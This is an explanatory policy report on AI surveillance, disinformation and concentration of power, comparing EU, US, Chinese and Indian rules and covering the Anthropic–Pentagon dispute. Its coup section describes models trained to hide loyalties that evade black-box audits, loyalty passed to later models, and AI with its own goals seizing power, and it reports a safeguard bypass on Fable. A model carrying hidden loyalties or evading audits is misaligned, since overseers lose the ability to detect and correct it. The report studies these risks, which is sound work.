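Surveillance alone therefore probably cannot make a government permanent, though it may well help one last longer. Surveillance is more dangerous when combined with AI that replaces the soldiers and officials who might disobey, and that combination would be closer to a seizure of power.

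### Does any government call it a catastrophe?

The main AI policies of the EU, the United States, India and China do not class mass surveillance as a catastrophic risk, so the democracies among them do not differ from China on this point. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act bans some forms of surveillance as an "unacceptable risk". That term covers practices the EU will not tolerate, whether or not they could cause a disaster. For example, the Act also uses it to ban software that reads the emotions of office workers.

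The Act's preamble justifies the limits on live face recognition by citing the technology's effects on private life and freedom of assembly. The four large-scale risks that developers must always assess under the EU's Code of Practice do not include surveillance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise discusses the monitoring of whole populations under the right to privacy. The panel's summary mentions "catastrophic outcomes" in a separate passage about malicious private users and AI systems that escape control.

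States have nevertheless condemned mass surveillance together. The UN General Assembly expressed concern about it in 2013, without a vote, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American spying. In November 2021 the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics under which AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China, Russia and India were members, but the United States was not then. On paper, the members recognized the risk and made a commitment, though not a binding one. The recommendation does not define mass surveillance, so each government can describe its own system as ordinary policing.

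### Europe's bans and their exceptions

The AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | General use | Searches for missing people and certain victims, prevention of terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes |
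| Face databases | Indiscriminate collection of photos from the internet or security cameras | Targeted collection |
| Crime prediction | Predictions about a person based only on profiling or personality | Support for human judgements based on facts linked to a crime |
| Sorting people by face or body | Inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Some labelling of lawfully acquired data, including by police |
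| Emotion recognition | Use at work and in education | Medical and safety uses, and use elsewhere under other rules |

To use an exception for live recognition, police need a national law that permits it and approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk but legal.

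In 2025, Hungary changed its law to let police use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Budapest's Pride march. Civil liberties groups said this broke the EU's AI Act, since attending a march is not a serious crime. But the Act's strictest limits apply only to live identification, so police could argue that they were checking photographs afterwards.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. An intelligence agency may therefore run a system that the Act prohibits the police from using, subject only to national law and other human rights rules.

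The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy with a similar gap. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. Governments usually justify secret surveillance as national security, so the treaty is weakest where surveillance is hardest to challenge. Members report to one another on what they have done, but no inspectors check these reports.

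### China's cameras and China's privacy rules

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, people may install recognition equipment in a public place only if they need it for public security and put up clear signs.

Rules in force since June 2025 add limits on face recognition. A business may not make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work, and nobody may install face recognition in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets. Organisations that store the faces of 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities. The United States has no comparable federal law, but these protections mainly restrain landlords, shops and hotels. Separate rules on public cameras require operators to keep footage for at least 30 days and let the police and security services obtain it.

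Beijing has used AI-enabled surveillance most heavily in Xinjiang, where it says it is fighting terrorism. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from the region and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. Neither behavior is evidence of violence, so the app is hard to explain as ordinary policing.

China objects to mass surveillance by foreigners. In its 2020 Global Data Security Initiative, it called on states to oppose mass surveillance "against other States", but did not ask governments to stop surveilling their own people.

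### American and Indian practice

Americans have stronger protection in court. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to end most such purchases, but the Senate never passed it. Immigration officers have also begun using a phone app to identify people on the street by their faces.

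India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017. The country's 2023 data protection law lets the central government exempt its agencies for reasons including security and public order. After the 2020 Delhi riots, the home minister told parliament that police had used face recognition to identify more than 1,100 people. Delhi police later disclosed that they treat an 80% similarity between two faces as a match, a low threshold that makes false matches more likely.

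### Who sells the systems

Surveillance is an international matter because governments that cannot build these tools can buy them from abroad. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries and American companies had supplied 32. About half of the advanced democracies he studied used such systems. These figures are old. They also include police systems with very different safeguards, so they are better evidence of how widely the technology had spread than of abuse.

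Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy face recognition from China, especially in years of unrest, but did not find this pattern in American exports. Israel specialises in spyware, which breaks into phones and does not necessarily use AI. A later Carnegie count found that 74 governments had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023, and that 56 of them had used firms based in or connected to Israel.

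European companies have also sold surveillance technology to China. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a French company had supplied face recognition to the police in Shanghai. The EU requires licences for some surveillance exports, but the AI Act's bans apply only within the EU and do not stop companies from selling banned systems abroad. The United States put Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist in 2019 over Xinjiang. This restricted what they could buy from American suppliers, but other governments could still buy their cameras.

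### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Surveillance is also disputed within the United States. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

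Anthropic's chief executive objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for different reasons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because today's models are too unreliable, but he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence.

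Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Tapping everyone's phone without a warrant would be illegal, but buying records from a broker generally is not, so "all lawful uses" would include it.

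Hegseth's argument about democratic control has some merit, since voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, but they also cannot easily object to surveillance that the government keeps secret. Anthropic's limit was a weak safeguard because it existed only in the contract, and the company could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude or enforce the terms by technical means. The limit also protected only Americans, because Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. China's 2020 initiative, by contrast, objects to surveillance of other states but leaves Beijing free to monitor its own citizens.

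On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, so the military still had access to AI despite Anthropic's refusal. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reports that members of both parties criticized the treatment of Anthropic, including the Republican senator Thom Tillis, who called it "sophomoric".

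Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, a senior Pentagon official had written "we are very close here" about a new contract. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

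In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority relied on a broader 2018 law and held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic could not switch off a model already in use, but it could train the next version to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered lawful. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

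On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

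Even if Anthropic wins, it will be for Congress to decide how far the government may watch Americans with AI, because the court case concerns only how the government may treat a supplier. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June listed domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons among the risks of advanced AI. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill contains detailed rules on autonomous weapons, but its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

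## Disinformation and who may control information

Governments that monitor what people write often also want to influence what they read. Nearly all governments oppose disinformation, so they appear to agree on this issue. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the signatories, including the United States and China, expressed concern that advanced AI might amplify disinformation. In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote, though Russia distanced itself from the result. In the compact, governments promised to cooperate against false information and hate speech online.

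However, states use "disinformation" to mean different dangers. China and Russia mainly fear content that threatens their political order, whether or not it is true. This view is known as information sovereignty. The EU and many other democracies worry about false or manipulative content that keeps people from reliable information and free debate, a view known as information integrity. The Trump administration objects that governments fighting disinformation are censoring people.

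### Information sovereignty

In 1999 Russia gave the UN a list of threats that included "unauthorized transboundary influence through information", according to *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015). The phrase covers true information as well as false. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code for all states, the *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2011). Under the code, governments would help each other curb information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermined another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". Information that undermines stability could be accurate, such as a true report that a bank is failing.

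The sponsors, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, proposed a milder version in 2015. McKune's comparison of the two texts shows that the new version dropped the duty to curb destabilising information. Instead, states would promise not to use technology to interfere in each other's affairs "with the aim of undermining their political, economic and social stability". The sponsors also removed a condition that online speech must comply with national law and referred instead to the UN's covenant on civil and political rights.

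The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the SCO member states' initiative* (2015) presented this as an expanded section on human rights. McKune objects that the new section is mostly about the restrictions the covenant allows and does not mention privacy. China has never ratified the covenant. Grigsby (2015), in *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*, writes that many Western governments had dismissed the first version as an excuse for controlling online content, and that the second was probably meant to win over developing countries. The General Assembly adopted neither version.

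China applies the same idea to AI at home. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require public chatbots to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. The list of banned content ends with "fake and harmful information." A company that finds illegal content must stop it and report it to the authorities, and regulators can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

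The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) turns these principles into tests. It lists 31 risks, with political ones first, and does not mention loss of control. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Developers also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding forbidden content. A model cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether, because it must also answer acceptable questions on subjects such as China's political system and history.

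Political content is therefore central to Chinese AI policy. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls control over political content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. China is also concerned about foreign influence. In its 2024 framework, TC260 warned of threats to "ideological security" and of "cognitive warfare", in which AI is used to spread fake news and interfere in other countries' affairs.

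Democracies share some of this concern. In 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and in 2024 the US Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, partly because it feared that Beijing could manipulate what Americans saw. But both measures targeted companies linked to a foreign state, while Chinese rules also restrict what citizens may say about their own government.

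### Information integrity

The United Nations' Global Principles for Information Integrity, published in June 2024, call for a "pluralistic information space" in which people can find reliable information and express themselves freely. They attribute disinformation partly to advertising, which rewards platforms for showing people content that provokes strong emotions. They also treat an independent, free and pluralistic press as necessary for information integrity, a condition the Chinese system would not meet.

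UN officials wrote these principles after consulting governments, so the principles are not an agreement between states. Governments did agree on the Global Digital Compact, but they made milder demands in it, asking companies to label AI-made material and explain how they deal with harmful content.

The EU has made some measures against disinformation compulsory. Under its Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The act does not make statements illegal just because they are false. The AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Those who publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) must generally disclose that the content is artificial.

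Someone still has to decide what is false. In 2023, India's government made a rule that let it set up a unit to identify false news about its own work, but the Bombay High Court struck the rule down in 2024. Brazil gives the job to its electoral court, which banned deepfakes in campaigns in 2024. This keeps the decision away from the governing party but gives judges considerable power over political speech.

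### The free-speech objection

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an order in which he accused the previous government of censoring Americans "under the guise" of fighting misinformation. His administration then closed an FBI task force on foreign influence and the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies use the framework voluntarily, so this did not change what they may legally do, but it signaled that the US government no longer considered misinformation an AI risk they should manage.

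The administration has also acted against foreigners. In July 2025 it imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had ordered platforms to remove posts and accounts. In December it lifted those sanctions and barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. Measures that the United States regards as protecting free speech can therefore look like foreign interference to Brazil or the EU.

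The objection has some merit, because official views of what is false can change. Facebook removed claims that Covid-19 was man-made for several months in 2021, then allowed them again when the virus's origin seemed less certain. But the administration has applied its principle inconsistently, since it has revoked foreign students' visas over their political views. It is also concerned about propaganda, and the same Action Plan calls for the government to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

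### One video before an election

Suppose an AI-made video appears three days before an election, with an artificial presenter accusing the ruling party of stuffing ballot boxes. The table shows how a government would judge the video if it applied each position consistently, which governments often fail to do.

| The video | Information sovereignty | Information integrity | Free-speech objection |
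|---|---|---|---|
| False, made at home | Remove it and punish the maker | Label and correct it, limit its spread, and remove it if it is illegal | Leave it up and let the party reply or sue |
| True, made at home | Probably remove it as a threat to stability | Label it as AI-made and protect it | Leave it up |
| Sent openly from abroad | Block it as interference, even if true | Treat it much like a video made at home | Leave it up, since citizens may listen to foreigners |
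| Sent from abroad by people posing as locals | Block it, even if true | Remove the fake accounts, even if the claim is true | Expose or prosecute any fraud, but do not order platforms to remove the claim |

Whether the video's accusation is true matters most under information integrity. Under information sovereignty, a true accusation may be more dangerous to the ruling party than a false one, because the party cannot disprove it. Under the free-speech objection, the government should leave the video alone whether or not the accusation is true.

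Perhaps nobody will know until after the vote whether the accusation is true. An information-sovereignty system leaves the decision to a government run by the accused party. Information integrity relies on platforms, fact-checkers or courts, which may be slow or biased, and the free-speech position relies on voters, who may be wrong. The ruling party could also dismiss genuine evidence as a deepfake, an advantage that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the "liar's dividend".

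Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested on more than 15,000 Americans whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. Doing so won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. Video evidence may become less effective against this tactic as people learn how convincing AI-made videos have become.

### How persuasive AI is

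Several large experiments have found that chatbots can change people's political views. In the largest, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive version moved people who initially disagreed with it by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. For some conversations, roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later.

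Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so a 51% gain would turn an eight-point shift into one of about 12 points. According to the UN panel, developers can train small open models to be as persuasive as frontier ones, so a government could not prevent misuse by regulating only the largest companies. The panel also reports that 15% to 40% of claims by models optimised for persuasion were probably misinformation, and that false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

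Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real campaigns, in a study published in *Nature* the same month. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the measured effect of television-style advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

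All these participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas most voters ignore political messages. In a hypothetical country with 10 million voters, half support the governing party. An opposition group gets 2% of those supporters to talk to its chatbot, which changes the minds of one in ten, and 40% of those remain persuaded on election day. The group wins over 4,000 voters and improves its margin by 8,000 votes, or 0.08 percentage points, which would decide only an extremely close election.

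The owner of an everyday assistant could instead secretly bias it, and would not need to find an audience. If half of the governing party's supporters used that assistant, and it had the same effect on each user, the margin would change by two percentage points. Governments may also influence chatbots indirectly, through the news the models learn from. The UN panel cites a study of 37 countries in which models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably.

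### What happened in real elections

Studies of actual campaigns have mostly found small effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigning and estimated that contact and advertising changed almost nobody's choice of candidate in general elections. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter and found no measurable effect on users' attitudes or voting. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of them were strong Republicans and so needed little persuading.

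These studies predate today's chatbots. Evidence from 2024, when more than 70 countries held or had scheduled national elections, is more relevant, but it still covers models weaker than today's. Researchers cited by the UN panel found 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries over the year to July 2024, a small number for so many campaigns. The Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral pieces of AI content in the British, French and European elections that year, and no evidence that they had changed a result.

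The UN panel refers in one passage to documented cases of deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections, but later acknowledges that experts dispute whether AI interfered in the best-known cases. The later passage reflects the evidence better. In Slovakia in 2023, for example, a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing how to rig the vote spread two days before the election. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

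Romania is the most serious case. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had been far behind in the polls and declared no campaign spending, won the first round of the presidential election with 23% of the vote. Intelligence documents described about 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts promoting him and $381,000 in payments from one user. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The UN panel considers this the first annulment of a presidential election because of digital interference.

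Almost every part of the case is disputed. Romanian officials blamed Russia, which denied involvement, while the news site Snoop reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for a campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. TikTok rejected findings that it had shown test accounts far more of his content than his rival's. The judges mentioned undisclosed use of AI, but most of the published evidence concerned paid influencers and coordinated accounts. No one has established how many votes any of this activity changed.

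Governments also drew different lessons. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok, while US Vice President JD Vance accused Romania of cancelling an election on the "flimsy suspicions" of an intelligence agency. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's legal advisory body, accepted that online campaigning could justify an annulment but warned that courts should not rely only on secret intelligence.

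Romania's authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, and in May 2025 voters elected the centrist Nicușor Dan. The annulment damaged trust, but the country kept its elections, so this was not a catastrophe even in the broad sense. Neither the experiments nor the elections are evidence that AI persuasion can permanently end self-government. The experiments do show that AI persuasion could decide a close vote, and a winner who then took over the courts and the press could make the harm last. Forgeries could also provoke a war or mass killing, but propagandists have provoked both without AI.

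### Labels and foreign impersonation

China, the EU and India all require labels on some AI-made content. Labels suit every position in one respect, because a regulator can check whether a video is artificial without deciding whether its message is true. But the labels serve different purposes. The EU's are meant to inform the audience, while China's rules of September 2025 also require hidden labels identifying the service that made the content. If a user asks for a version without a visible label, the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months, which could help police find the maker of our election video.

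The United States has no general federal labelling law. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down, on free-speech grounds, a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. American companies do label some content voluntarily, and they could adopt a common technical format with Chinese and European companies. A shared format would be useful, but it would not mean that their governments agreed on when labels should be compulsory or who should be able to trace the content's maker.

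Opposition to foreign interference has a longer history. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which set out the agreed norms against hacking, also stressed respect for human rights and non-intervention in other states' internal affairs. The UN General Assembly later welcomed both commitments, but they can conflict. If an American broadcaster reports on corruption in China, the US government may defend the coverage as free expression, while the Chinese government may condemn it as intervention.

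Governments also disagree about what counts as foreign interference. Microsoft reported that a group linked to the Chinese state had used AI-made audio to influence Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, the first time Microsoft had seen a state-backed group do this in a foreign election. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it could promise not to interfere abroad and still claim that the promise did not cover Taiwan.

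States agree much more firmly on sexual deepfakes. The United States made it a crime in 2025 to publish them without consent, the EU has banned AI apps that create them, and China prohibits all pornography. These laws protect many people, especially women and girls, but have little to do with elections or catastrophe.

A promise not to fake the voice or face of another government's officials would be closer to both. In 2025 an impostor used an AI-made voice to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contact three foreign ministers. A similar call during a military crisis could be extremely dangerous, whichever view of disinformation the governments hold. Governments could make this promise without agreeing on what is true or what citizens may read, and could include Taiwan's officials by name without settling Taiwan's status. They would still have no reliable way to prove who had made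 a fake, but an official who received a suspicious call could check it over an established line.

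## Concentration of power through AI

Some researchers regard the concentration of power through AI as a possible catastrophe because AI could reduce a leader's need for other people's cooperation. An election winner who takes over the courts and the press still needs officials to carry out orders and soldiers to protect the government, and AI could remove some of that need. When governments complain about concentration, they usually mean that a few countries and companies have most of the world's AI.

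"Concentration of power through AI" covers at least three worries. One is unequal capacity, where a handful of countries and firms hold most of the computing power, chips and leading models. Another is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group would use AI to seize a state or keep control of one illegally. The third is gradual disempowerment, in which people would slowly lose influence as AI took over their work, even if nobody planned it.

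A company with enormous data centres still has to obey courts and regulators, so unequal capacity alone does not create unchecked power. A coup or gradual disempowerment could permanently remove such checks, and either would then be a catastrophe in the broad sense.

### Who has the computing power

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, about 55% of the total, which was well below the country's share of computing power. Chinese institutions produced 35, about 33%, and the rest of the world produced 13.

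The panel counts clusters by location, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. It includes only known clusters, which Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, who compiled the data, estimated at 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. China's share may be too low if its companies disclose less than American ones.

The leading countries also depend on others. The panel reports that at some stages of making AI chips, a single company has at least 80% of the market. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes the chips themselves. The Netherlands therefore has more influence over AI than its share of computing power would suggest.

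The panel warns that this concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", but says little about how. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a company's lead in data and computing power could keep growing until people could hardly take part in society without its systems, and how a state could use AI for surveillance and to automate its administration.

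Spreading AI more evenly between countries would not necessarily prevent coups. If 50 more governments had their own large data centres, the world's computing power would be less concentrated, but their leaders might be able to use AI in place of their officials.

### How AI could help a small group seize a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest version of the argument. It begins with the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. Other people have to block the roads, arrest the opposition and keep the ministries running, and they can refuse.

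In December 2024, for example, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them acted slowly, and some commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within about six hours of declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office, it credited the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

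An armed drone or an automated ministry will carry out orders that a person might refuse, unless someone has designed it not to. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey only about 12% of the time. If AI replaces 15 of them, the other five will all obey about 59% of the time. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions are not independent, but the plot is still easier when fewer people have to join it.

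*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to existing dictators, who need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. If AI did this work and obeyed the dictator, he would no longer depend on those supporters. He would no longer have to fear the insiders who have removed most authoritarian leaders, and surveillance could help him guard against threats from everyone else.

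Military AI built to obey a president's orders would also obey illegal orders, which soldiers have a duty to refuse. A president could demand such a system openly, and the demand might sound like a call for ordinary civilian control of the armed forces.

A model's loyalty could also be secret. A company's leader, or a small group of its engineers, might train a model to seem neutral while serving them. If that model then helped to develop later ones, it could pass the loyalty on. Very few people might know about this loyalty by the time armies and ministries depended on the models.

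A small group that kept the strongest models to itself would have something like a huge staff of hackers, planners and propagandists, while its opponents would have only weaker models. Such restrictions can begin for good reasons. For example, Anthropic tightly limited access to Mythos because of fears about hacking. The UN panel notes that private companies make many of the decisions about who gets a model internally.

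The plotters in this argument could be heads of state, generals or company executives. An executive may have the best models but no army, while a president has an army but usually depends on companies for AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a way for an executive to get an army, since someone who hacked into an automated one would gain control of it and not just disable it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to powerful systems. They also want military AI to follow the law rather than one person's wishes. None of these measures requires a country to have less AI.

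### Objections to the coup argument

No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and armies are still made up mostly of people. Critics can reasonably doubt that machines will replace them soon. Davidson and colleagues reply that plotters need not automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out of the way. The rest did stay out, but partly because they expected the plotters to win or sympathised with them, and a few thousand drones would not guarantee either.

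Rival companies, courts and opposition parties will also have AI and could use it to detect a plot. The best open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones. A lead of a few months would give plotters a modest advantage unless AI greatly accelerates AI research, in which case the lead could become a very large difference in ability. But even equal access to models would not help a court much against a president who controlled the only drone army.

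A third doubt is whether AI would make coups harder. Soldiers can be frightened or bribed, whereas a well-designed AI system might refuse every illegal order. The proposed safeguards aim for this, but those in charge can change the design. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seeking leaders might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. A refusal built into military AI would therefore protect a country only if removing it needed the agreement of several institutions, such as parliament and the courts.

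Hidden loyalties may also be hard to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors mostly missed the loyalties in specially built test models when they could only question the models, but checks of the training data found them reliably. This supports giving auditors access to training data, though a company's leaders could withhold it.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI. If it had goals of its own, they might help it take power and then lose control of it. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would be even more dangerous.

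The safeguards also carry risks. Giving more institutions access to a model that can hack or help design a pathogen creates more opportunities for theft and misuse. 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but says that badly executed plans could backfire and that most people should keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.

The argument is strong on what has stopped coups in the past but much weaker on when AI could overcome those obstacles. It justifies inexpensive precautions now, especially rules about whom military AI must obey, because such rules are easier to write before a government depends on the systems.

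### Losing influence without a coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and voters. If AI does most of the work and taxes on its output fund most of the state, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want.

People could hand power to AI through steps that each look sensible. A company might replace its managers because AI makes better decisions, and a ministry might do the same to keep up. AI-run companies could then use their wealth to influence laws and culture. People might eventually be unable to reverse this shift, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody planned it.

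Hadshar described a related scenario to 80,000 Hours, in which voters grow richer and happily elect whoever offers them the most, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This scenario falls between a coup and gradual disempowerment because a small group gains control without breaking the law.

Oil states are a partial precedent. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway has stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. People could likewise use their votes to tax AI companies and keep certain decisions for humans while they still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition puts companies and countries that show such restraint at a disadvantage.

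### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It was not strictly an order to shut the models down, though some accounts describe it as one. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

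A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order came ten days after Trump set up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models before release. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to such models.

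Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed turned up only minor, known software flaws that other public models could find. This is Anthropic's own account, and it had a commercial interest in restoring the models.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, Miller reported (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic restored access with an additional filter against attempts to bypass its safeguards, Kanchwala reported (*Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

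Many Europeans drew a lesson about unequal capacity from the suspension. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, said it had made the "kill switch" real and compared it with Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order from Trump. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians as different as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for AI sovereignty. The European Commission was more cautious. Its spokesperson said it was assessing the implications for EU users, according to *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*.

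A commentary from the privacy association IAPP disagreed with the "kill switch" description and treated the order as a disputed safety measure that used the wrong legal tool. The order probably was not aimed at Europe, because export controls, which apply to foreigners, were the only tool immediately available, and Americans lost the models too.

IAPP is probably right about the motive, but the French council's concern does not depend on it. A ministry in Paris that relied on Fable would have lost access that evening whatever Washington intended. The next such order could cut off foreigners but not Americans if companies start checking their users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, says that companies now need to consider whether to do so.

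The order can also support opposite conclusions about the coup argument. People who mainly fear AI companies could find it reassuring that an elected government stopped one within hours, while those who mainly fear presidents could object that officials decided who may use the strongest models without publishing their reasons. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The order gave no group exclusive access, since every customer lost the models, but the government could use a power with so few conditions to grant it.

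### What governments have said together

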